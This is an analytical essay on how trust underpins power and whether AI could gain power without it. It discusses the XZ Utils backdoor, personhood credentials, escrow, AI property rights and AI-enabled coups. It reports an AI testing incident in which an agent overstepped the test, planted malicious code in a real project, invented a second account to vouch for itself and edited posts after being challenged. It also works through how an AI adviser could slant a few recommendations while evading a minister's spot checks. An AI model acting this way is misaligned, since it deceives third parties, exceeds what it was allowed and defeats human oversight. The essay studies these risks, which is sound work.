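Whoever put the backdoor into XZ Utils needed the trust of its volunteer maintainer, Lasse Collin, and gained it mainly by doing useful work on the project. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how an attacker using the name "Jia Tan" was a diligent and effective contributor for over two years. Jia Tan began sending small improvements in late 2021, and they still look harmless.

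Other names soon appeared on the project's mailing list. In April 2022, "Jigar Kumar" complained that Collin had not yet accepted one of Jia Tan's changes, although Cox notes that he had already accepted four others. In May, "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained a related version of the software, and Collin apologised for being slow. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, lists Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens as three identities that pressed Collin to hand over the project. Nobody has proved that one party controlled all three, but Kumar and Ens seem to have left almost no other trace online.

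Neither of them had any standing, but they hardly needed Collin's trust. They only had to make him, an overstretched volunteer, feel that his users were impatient. Jia Tan, who was already helping, was then the obvious solution.

Collin eventually let Jia Tan change the code directly and publish new versions. In February 2024, Jia Tan released one with a hidden backdoor, which would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux computers without logging in. Freund found it about five weeks later. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he explained that he had noticed remote logins using too much processor time and looked for the cause. The attacker had spent more than two years gaining this access, but was exposed while most people were still using older versions of XZ Utils, before the backdoor could do much damage.

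Counting links from honest people would not have helped here, because Collin really did trust Jia Tan. Requiring a longer record of harmless changes would not have helped either, because those changes were like the small loans a swindler repays before keeping a large one.

It is hard to tell how much the false accounts added. A few complaints on a mailing list would not have won the position without two years of good work, and that work might have been enough on its own, though it would have taken somewhat longer.

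### Mythos 5 and the invented reviewer

In July 2026, an AI agent tried over about a day and a half to get malicious code into an open-source project. It was taking part in a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models, told agents based on seven models to break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

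The test conditions were very permissive. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said this lack of monitoring was the common factor between the incident and recent ones at AI companies.

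In the worst run, the instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) says this made it very difficult, if not impossible, to succeed within the rules. The mistake doesn't explain all the overstepping, because the institute found that agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

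Mythos 5 wrongly decided that a public project on GitHub was connected to the test network. It offered the project a bug fix containing hidden malicious code, and a member of the public warned that the fix was malware. The agent then used a second account to pose as an unconnected reviewer who had found the code safe. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to time the comment so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, adds that the agent sent messages to maintainers under invented names and edited its earlier posts after people challenged it.

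A maintainer refused the change, and the institute found no evidence that the incident had caused real-world harm.

Kai Gritun had openly built up a record of accepted changes under one account. Mythos 5 instead tried to win trust without a record, by using a second account to vouch for the first. Jia Tan's apparent helpers vouched for someone whose work Collin had already accepted several times, but Mythos 5's reviewer had no history and was vouching for an account at most two days old. The maintainer in the Mythos 5 case could also read the code, and so had little need to rely on either account.

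I don't find this failure very reassuring. The institute says that in several cases the agents came close to succeeding, and human vigilance made the difference. An agent with months to work could do useful work first, as Jia Tan did, and could do it for many projects at once. One agent in the test also left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. A false identity can therefore keep building a record after the agent that created it has stopped running.

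In October, Anthropic and the institute each published a study of why the agent behaved this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs that affected real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports what happened when Anthropic replayed the worst run without real internet access. When the replays started early in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Such edits made little difference once the attack was under way, when Mythos 5 stopped by itself in 2% of replays without them and 5% with them.

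The institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the run from just before the agent submitted the malicious code. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 still attacked in every replay, though it often said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 replays out of 25. This seems to fit Anthropic's finding that the model was much easier to dissuade before it had settled on a plan.

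Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or less. Anthropic's newer models hardly ever did it, but they were also more likely to suspect that they were being tested, so they may be less restrained when they don't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because the model usually concluded that the results it saw were fabricated.

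### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Douceur's result suggests that counting people reliably requires an authority to verify them, but many people would rather not show their passport to every website. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", digital certificates that let people prove they are human without revealing who they are.

An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials, then puts one on their phone. When they join a website, the phone uses the credential to prove mathematically that they hold a valid one and to generate a code unique to them on that site. If they try to open a second account there, the phone produces the same code and the site can refuse. The code is different on every other site, so comparing two sites' records would not reveal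 that they share a user. The issuer cannot track the user across sites either. The builder would then have one vote instead of 21, and a site that banned him could keep him out.

The main threat to privacy comes at enrolment, when the issuer has to tell people apart. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does this by scanning their irises. Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data in March 2024, and in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it had collected data there unlawfully and ordered it to delete that data. Issuers could use government documents instead, but the World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have no smartphone. If ordinary websites required a credential, these people would lose access, as would anyone whose government refused to issue one or revoked it.

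Having several credential issuers would make it harder for any one of them to shut people out. But if a site accepts credentials from five issuers, one person could get a credential from each and open five accounts. A single issuer would count people more accurately, but it would also have far more power over them.

People could also rent out their credentials. If a thousand people each let an AI system use theirs for $10 a month, a thousand apparently human accounts would cost $10,000 a month. That would deter someone selling phone chargers, but perhaps not a government trying to influence an election. A credential also doesn't show that its holder is honest. The Amazon reviewers were real customers, and if "Jia Tan" was one person, that person could have had a valid credential too.

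## When checking, collateral or liability replaces reputation

An Amazon customer relies on reviews because she can't test a phone charger before paying for it and can do little to a distant seller afterwards. Reputation matters most when both are true. She could buy from a stranger if she could test the charger first, if the seller had left a large deposit with someone reliable, or if she could easily sue him. An AI with no track record might therefore manage without one wherever people can check its work, hold its money as a deposit, or take somebody to court.

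### Proofs that nobody had to take on trust

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Solving the puzzle means working out whether a set of variables, each either true or false, can meet a list of conditions all at once. They hypothesized that the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted this. The company also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

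Two days later, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof himself, but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs. An internal Claude model had found another refutation, which Anthropic published as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both models' proofs were formalised in Lean, so people could check them without having to decide whether either model was honest.

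Mathematicians used to sometimes accept a proof they couldn't follow because they trusted its authors and others who had read it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls giving up on fully understanding some famous proofs, even after hearing the authors talk about them. An unknown author with an unreadable paper would have done badly. But when OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem about the difficulty of finding approximate solutions, experts took it seriously at once. Aaronson noted the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate, although apparently no human had understood it yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI.

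Someone still has to check that the computer verified the right statement. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, says the main risk is that somebody translates a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean confirms a different theorem. An outsider can often rule this out without following the proof. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, confirmed that the Lean statement expressed the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound. He also calculated that the new algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle is far too large for any computer to store. The theorem is true, but the algorithm has no practical use, which checking the proof in Lean could not show.

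The written paper may also differ from the proof that the computer checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about x³ − x² − x + 1 with a false argument for it, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to translate this argument into Lean, but it wrote a correct proof instead. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For example, one estimate in OpenAI's paper uses four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version uses five. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean shows the theorem is correct. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check it separately or trust whoever wrote it.

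A correct theorem is also weak evidence about whom to hire, because a department appoints a professor for decades of future work, which no proof checker can inspect. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) worries that AI makes it hard to tell what an author contributed to a paper. Candidates may be misleading about how they used AI, and AI now seems to write many recommendation letters. A group of theorists has suggested that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test how well the candidate understands them.

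### Judgement without a checker

A judgment about which research is worth doing is much harder to check than a proof. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. A Claude model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals, chosen because the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

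The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would have matched those preferences 77% of the time. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points either way, so even the 60% might be luck. A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

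A longer test would still have to use people's opinions as the right answers. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. An AI that judged better than the researchers would disagree with them wherever they were wrong, and the test would count each disagreement as a mistake. Such an AI would probably have to gain trust as a person does, by making choices that turn out well over several years.

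Political and managerial advice is harder still to check. If an adviser persuades a minister to delay a bill until spring and it passes, nobody can find out whether it would have passed in the autumn. The minister can check parts of the advice, such as how many members have promised their votes, but not the judgement that combines them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly argues that people can hand over an easily verified task without trusting whoever does it, but that open-ended research requires either a trusted delegate or expensive supervision. It also recommends tighter limits on irreversible actions, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it.

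### Deposits and escrow

When people cannot check a stranger in advance, they can ask for a deposit. Suppose a dealer needs a stranger to carry a £5,000 watch to a customer. If the stranger leaves £6,000 with the dealer, he would lose £1,000 by stealing the watch, so the dealer does not need to know whether he is honest. The stranger gets his deposit back after delivering the watch. At 5% annual interest, going without the money for a week costs him less than £6.

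He needs a larger deposit if he might get away with the theft. If he could swap the watch for a copy that the customer would notice only half the time, he would gain £5,000 for certain and lose the deposit half the time. To deter him, the deposit must satisfy:

deposit > gain from cheating / chance of getting caught

In this example, the deposit must be more than £10,000. If the chance of getting caught were 1%, it would have to be more than £500,000, which few strangers could provide. Deposits therefore work badly against bad advice or leaked secrets, which people may never trace to anyone.

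The dealer could cheat too, by keeping the deposit and claiming that the watch never arrived. In escrow, a third party holds the money until the deal is complete. Gatta and colleagues describe a version for AI agents called ERC-8183, which developers proposed for Ethereum in February 2026. The client pays into escrow before the agent starts, and an evaluator checks the finished work and decides whether to pay the agent or refund the client. The client and the agent have to trust the evaluator, but not each other. Trusting the evaluator is easy when the job is software that has to pass agreed tests, but much harder when it is a plan for entering the Brazilian market.

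An operator could supply an AI's deposit, as with stakes in agent markets. The operator would then have a reason to supervise the agent, although the agent might not care about losing the operator's money. A sensible operator would also want to trust the agent before risking much on it. The arrangement therefore still depends on the operator's trust in the AI, but any number of strangers can rely on the deposit instead of having to trust the AI themselves.

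An agent might instead use money it has earned. A payment system called x402, launched in May 2025, already lets software buy data and computing power with digital currency. But the agent would not own the money it controls. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under current law an AI's owner can take whatever the AI earns. A deposit also deters only an agent that wants the money back, and an AI that wanted the customer's home address might willingly lose £6,000 to get it.

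### Courts, licences and insurance

Few people leave a deposit when they order a sofa, because a court can make them pay later. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a buyer and a seller each get a payoff of 3 if they complete a sale and 1 if they do nothing. Without a court, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which whoever cheats gets 5 and leaves the other with 0, so they don't trade. If a court makes the cheater pay damages and costs, cheating brings only 2, so both prefer to keep the deal, even if they have never met.

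Licences and insurance help when a lawsuit would come too late or the defendant could not pay. A patient can let an unknown surgeon operate because a medical authority has examined the surgeon and could end her career. A homeowner can hire an unknown plumber who has insurance, because the homeowner only has to trust the insurer. If the insurer expects one job in 500 to cause a £50,000 flood, it has to charge at least £100 a job, which gives it a reason to find out which plumbers are careful.

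Nobody can sue an AI system today. It owns nothing a court could take, and a court cannot imprison it. Its owner can switch it off, but Salib and Goldstein argue that a capable system whose goals differed from its owner's would expect to be switched off whatever it did, so further threats would do little to deter it.

This makes little difference to most customers, who can sue the company behind the system. An AI acting alone would be in a much weaker position, partly because it could not sue either. A customer could take its work and refuse to pay, so the AI would need escrow or payment in advance.

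### A proposal for AI contract and property rights

Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, propose giving future AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights. The proposal covers systems that are at least as capable as humans and can pursue long-term goals of their own. Its purpose is to protect people, so it does not depend on whether AI is conscious.

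They argue that without such rights, humans and AIs with conflicting goals would each do best to attack first. In their model, a side that attacks while the other stays peaceful gets 5,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. A single trade earns each side only 3, but they can keep trading until one attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than 5,000, so both do better to keep trading.

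In this calculation, a distant trade is worth as much as an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just require more trades. But in their example, if each trade is worth even 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, and attacking looks better. The argument therefore works only if trade is frequent or valuable enough to outweigh impatience. That may well be true in a large economy, but the rights alone don't guarantee it.

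Salib and Goldstein also consider the objection that property would give AIs the means to overpower humanity. They reply that even an AI that could win has a reason not to attack while it gains more from trade, and that the law could withdraw its rights if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. Another objection is that human labour may become worthless. They expect people to keep a comparative advantage for a long time, so an AI would gain by leaving some tasks to them even if it could do every task better. They concede that the rights would do little good if that advantage ended. They also admit that war would remain possible if each side expected the other to attack.

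Another objection is that law may be unnecessary, because neighbours often settle disputes through informal norms and reputation. Salib and Goldstein answer that this works in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly, while trade with AIs would be vast and impersonal. Vast, impersonal trade could also make their own proposal hard to enforce. A court would have to work out which copy of a system had signed a contract and find its assets before it moved them. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a right to copy themselves, mainly because large numbers of copies could coordinate against people, but this limit might also help courts.

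### From selling software to commanding loyalty

An AI with hardly any reputation could sell simple software, because buyers can run it before they pay. They would need more assurance about a program with access to their payroll, since ordinary tests may miss a hidden backdoor like the one in XZ Utils.

If the law let an AI own £1 million in shares, it might borrow £500,000 against them from a bank that knew nothing else about it. But the loan would only turn wealth it already had into cash. To borrow more than it owned, it would need a guarantor, or a lender who believed it would repay.

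Leading an organisation depends much more on trust. A board can audit a chief executive's accounts, pay her partly in shares she cannot sell for years, and sue her if she steals. These measures protect the company against dishonesty better than against poor judgement, which may take years to show. Her staff also decide how much effort to put into work that no contract describes. If an AI were in charge, the board could still audit the accounts, but shares might not motivate the AI and a lawsuit would not hurt it.

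In a crisis, courts and deposits may be useless. No contract could have bound Rinaldo Albizzi's supporters to join his attack on Florence's city hall, because the fight would decide who controlled the courts. Salib and Goldstein see the same problem in any agreement between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, since a successful attack would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. The winner could also seize any deposit. People who risk exile for a leader therefore have to judge from his past whether he will stand by them, and guess whether the others will turn up.

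## Whether AI could gain power without being trusted itself

Rinaldo Albizzi failed to take Florence's city hall because too few of his supporters turned up. If machines could have taken the building for him, he would not have needed those supporters, and nobody but Albizzi would have had to trust the machines. So even if most power now depends on people's willing cooperation, that may change as AI systems do more of the work.

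An AI that people don't trust might still gain power by advising someone they do trust, or by dealing mainly with other AI systems. AI might also replace the people whose cooperation rulers need.

### One person who listens

If a minister follows an AI's advice, the AI gains some influence over everyone who obeys the minister, even if only the minister relies on it.

How much power an AI gains by manipulating a leader depends on what that leader can do alone. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators* that dictatorships are much more vulnerable than democracies. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media. To control an authoritarian state, it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual".

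Harari adds that Roman emperors had more to fear from their subordinates than from democratic revolutions. After the emperor Tiberius moved to Capri in AD 26, he left much of Rome's business to Sejanus, the commander of his guard. But in AD 31 Tiberius sent the Senate a letter denouncing Sejanus, who was dead by the end of the day, even though he had commanded thousands of soldiers. An AI adviser that nobody else trusted would have even less protection if the minister stopped listening.

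The minister would need a reason to stop, though. Suppose an AI makes 200 recommendations a year and slants ten of them towards its own aims. If the minister independently checks one recommendation in ten, and a check always exposes a slant, the chance that all ten go unnoticed is 0.9^10, or 35%. If the AI slants only two, the chance is 81%. It can therefore slant a few recommendations fairly safely, and would do best to choose important decisions that are hard to check, such as who gets a senior post.

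The minister's rivals have advisers too, so if the minister's AI recommends a poor candidate, the opposition's AI can quickly list the candidate's failings. This check is weaker if everyone consults the same model. Congress and the governors are separate obstacles only if they form their opinions separately, and a few companies make most of the leading models. A second copy of the minister's adviser might well repeat the first one's slant.

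An AI can gain power this way only if someone in authority already relies on it for judgments that are hard to check, and can act on those judgments without convincing many colleagues. Most of the power stays with that person, who keeps the office and can change advisers. The AI gains a little, as does anyone who can secretly alter the model.

### Companies run by AI

Grace listed trustworthiness among the advantages that AI systems may lack. One reply is that this lack will matter less once AIs can start their own companies, because they will then need to trust only one another, and some of them may be copies of each other.

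A café in Stockholm gives some idea of what such a company would still need from people. In April 2026, Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, put Mona, an AI agent running on Google's Gemini model, in charge of the café. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona negotiated with suppliers and hired staff. But its most urgent tasks included registering a food business, getting the landlord's approval and dealing with a $13,000 deposit. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that Andon Labs had given Mona the lease and some starting capital.

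Mona also applied to the police for permission to put seats outside. Andon Labs, quoted by Willison, said the police website did not require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedes use for many official purposes. Mona included its own sketch of the street, which it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision.

The café was not an obvious success. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reported in May that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Mona had also made mistakes, such as buying 6,000 napkins. A better model would probably make fewer of them, but it would still need a lease, money and a legal identity.

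Andon Labs also has a shop in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. They are formally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). They could therefore take the job without trusting Luna to pay them.

AI-run companies may eventually do most of their business with one another, but they could still depend heavily on people. If 99% of a company's dealings are with other AI-run companies and 1% are with an electricity supplier run by people, the supplier can still shut it down. A bank could do much the same by freezing its account, and a court could refuse to enforce its contracts.

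Trade among AIs might also make them less careful about keeping the peace with people, because each AI could buy what it needed from the others. Bales cites research finding that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many countries can make war more likely, because each country then relies less on any one partner. He suggests trade might therefore do most to prevent conflict between people and AI if there were only one advanced AI.

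### Whether copies can trust each other

Copies of the same model may find it easier to trust each other than strangers do, because each can predict roughly how the other will think. Suppose two agents agree on a sale with the payoffs from Salib and Goldstein's example: 3 each if both keep the deal, 1 each if neither does, and 5 for a lone cheat, whose partner gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice as the first. The first agent can then expect:

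- 3p if it keeps the deal
- p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p, if it cheats

Keeping the deal is better if p is more than 5/7, or about 71%. For identical copies in identical positions, p could easily be higher than that, though it might not be for two strangers.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is good reasoning. Some think that even perfect copies should cheat, because neither one's choice causes the other's, and each does better by cheating whatever the other does.

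In practice, copies of an AI would rarely be in identical positions. If one works for the buyer and another for the seller, their instructions give them conflicting aims. Each would have to verify that the other was a copy and that no operator had recently changed its instructions. Copies also share weaknesses, so a lie that deceives one will probably deceive the rest.

Bales thinks cooperation among AIs depends partly on whether they have better ways of cooperating with one another than with people, and on whether people have anything to offer AI allies. People who control electricity, money and courts have a lot to offer. If several AI systems are competing for power, people could side with some against others.

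Companies run by AI could become powerful in their own right if the law let them own property and sign contracts, or if their human owners signed everything and stopped paying attention. For now, the owners have the power. In a discussion of *Gradual disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, one commenter argues that shareholders would still get most of the surplus from these companies. Shareholders already profit from companies they barely understand, but partly because they can replace the managers and courts enforce their rights. Both would have to remain true.

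### Rulers who no longer need people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could let a small group take over a country without much human help. In the past, anyone who seized power needed many people to take part or at least stand aside. Advanced AI could do the work of soldiers and officials instead. A head of state might openly build AI systems loyal only to himself, or a developer might hide such a loyalty in systems that a government then buys. A few people might also have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning or hacking.

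Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, describes a protection that exists because institutions need people: most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, and employees can refuse illegal work or report it. Automation could remove this protection without any change in the law.

Refusal could become much less effective long before machines did everything. Suppose a ruler's illegal order succeeds if at least 6,000 of an army's 10,000 soldiers obey it, whether they are people or machines. If all the soldiers are people, the order fails if more than 40% of them refuse. If 5,000 are machines that always obey, the ruler needs only 1,000 of the 5,000 people, so the order fails only if more than 80% of them refuse. Once 6,000 are machines, the order succeeds even if every person refuses.

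When machines replace a general's officers, his friendships with those officers become less valuable because the ruler no longer needs them. The machines don't acquire those friendships or any other social capital. In Emerson's terms, the ruler depends less on people, and whoever controls the machines gains power.

The ruler still has to trust the AI, however. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that somebody who used AI to seize power would have to rely on it and could not easily use people to control it. An AI with other aims could then take power for itself. A ruler who replaces disloyal generals with AI might therefore end up like Harari's manipulated dictator, with fewer people to turn to for help.

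Such a coup would be possible only if armies and ministries had already given machines both the jobs and the authority to act without human approval. *The coup that arrived early*, a 2026 response to the report, argues that what the report treats as a future event has already begun. One of its examples is an emergency meeting about the risk of cyberattacks, which the US Treasury secretary and the head of the central bank held with bank executives after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The meeting suggests that one company's model can alarm a government, which is far short of replacing its soldiers.

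### Losing power without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose power gradually, even if no AI or person tries to seize it. As machines become better than people at most work, employers need fewer workers, and governments have less reason to look after citizens whose labour they no longer need. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which may change what they want. These changes could reinforce one another, since people who lose their wages may also lose influence over the politicians who could protect them.

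Davidson, who also co-wrote the coup report, doubts that everyone would lose power this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough, he argues that some people would still own capital and could have AI invest it for them, so power would become concentrated among those owners. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let competition ruin them. Truthful AI advisers could warn them, and a group that small could probably reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power to AI that works as intended is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

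Defenders of the theory reply that formal power can become empty. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. An owner whose AI makes every investment could end up in a similar position, and would also depend on the state to protect the property. But English kings noticed when they were losing their powers, and Charles I was executed after fighting a civil war over his.

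Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to organise against AI, as the Luddites did when they smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. People whose jobs depend on AI companies may organise to defend AI. He also expects countries to differ. The European Union, for instance, may cope with job losses better than the United States because it protects workers more strongly.

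This is a fair criticism, but resistance works best while people still have something to withhold. Hollywood's writers could strike over AI and other issues in 2023 because studios needed scripts. A strike by people whose jobs machines already do would cost their employers nothing. Jedlička accepts that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent a revolution. Much therefore depends on whether people organise before their work becomes unnecessary.

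If Davidson is right, a small number of owners and officials will gain the power that everyone else loses. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, those owners and officials may eventually become as powerless as the King, while AI systems make decisions that serve the institutions they work for. Either outcome requires institutions to let AI do most paid work and make many decisions without human approval. Fisher wants legislatures and courts to have their own AI soon to oversee the executive, because citizens may later have too little power to insist on it.
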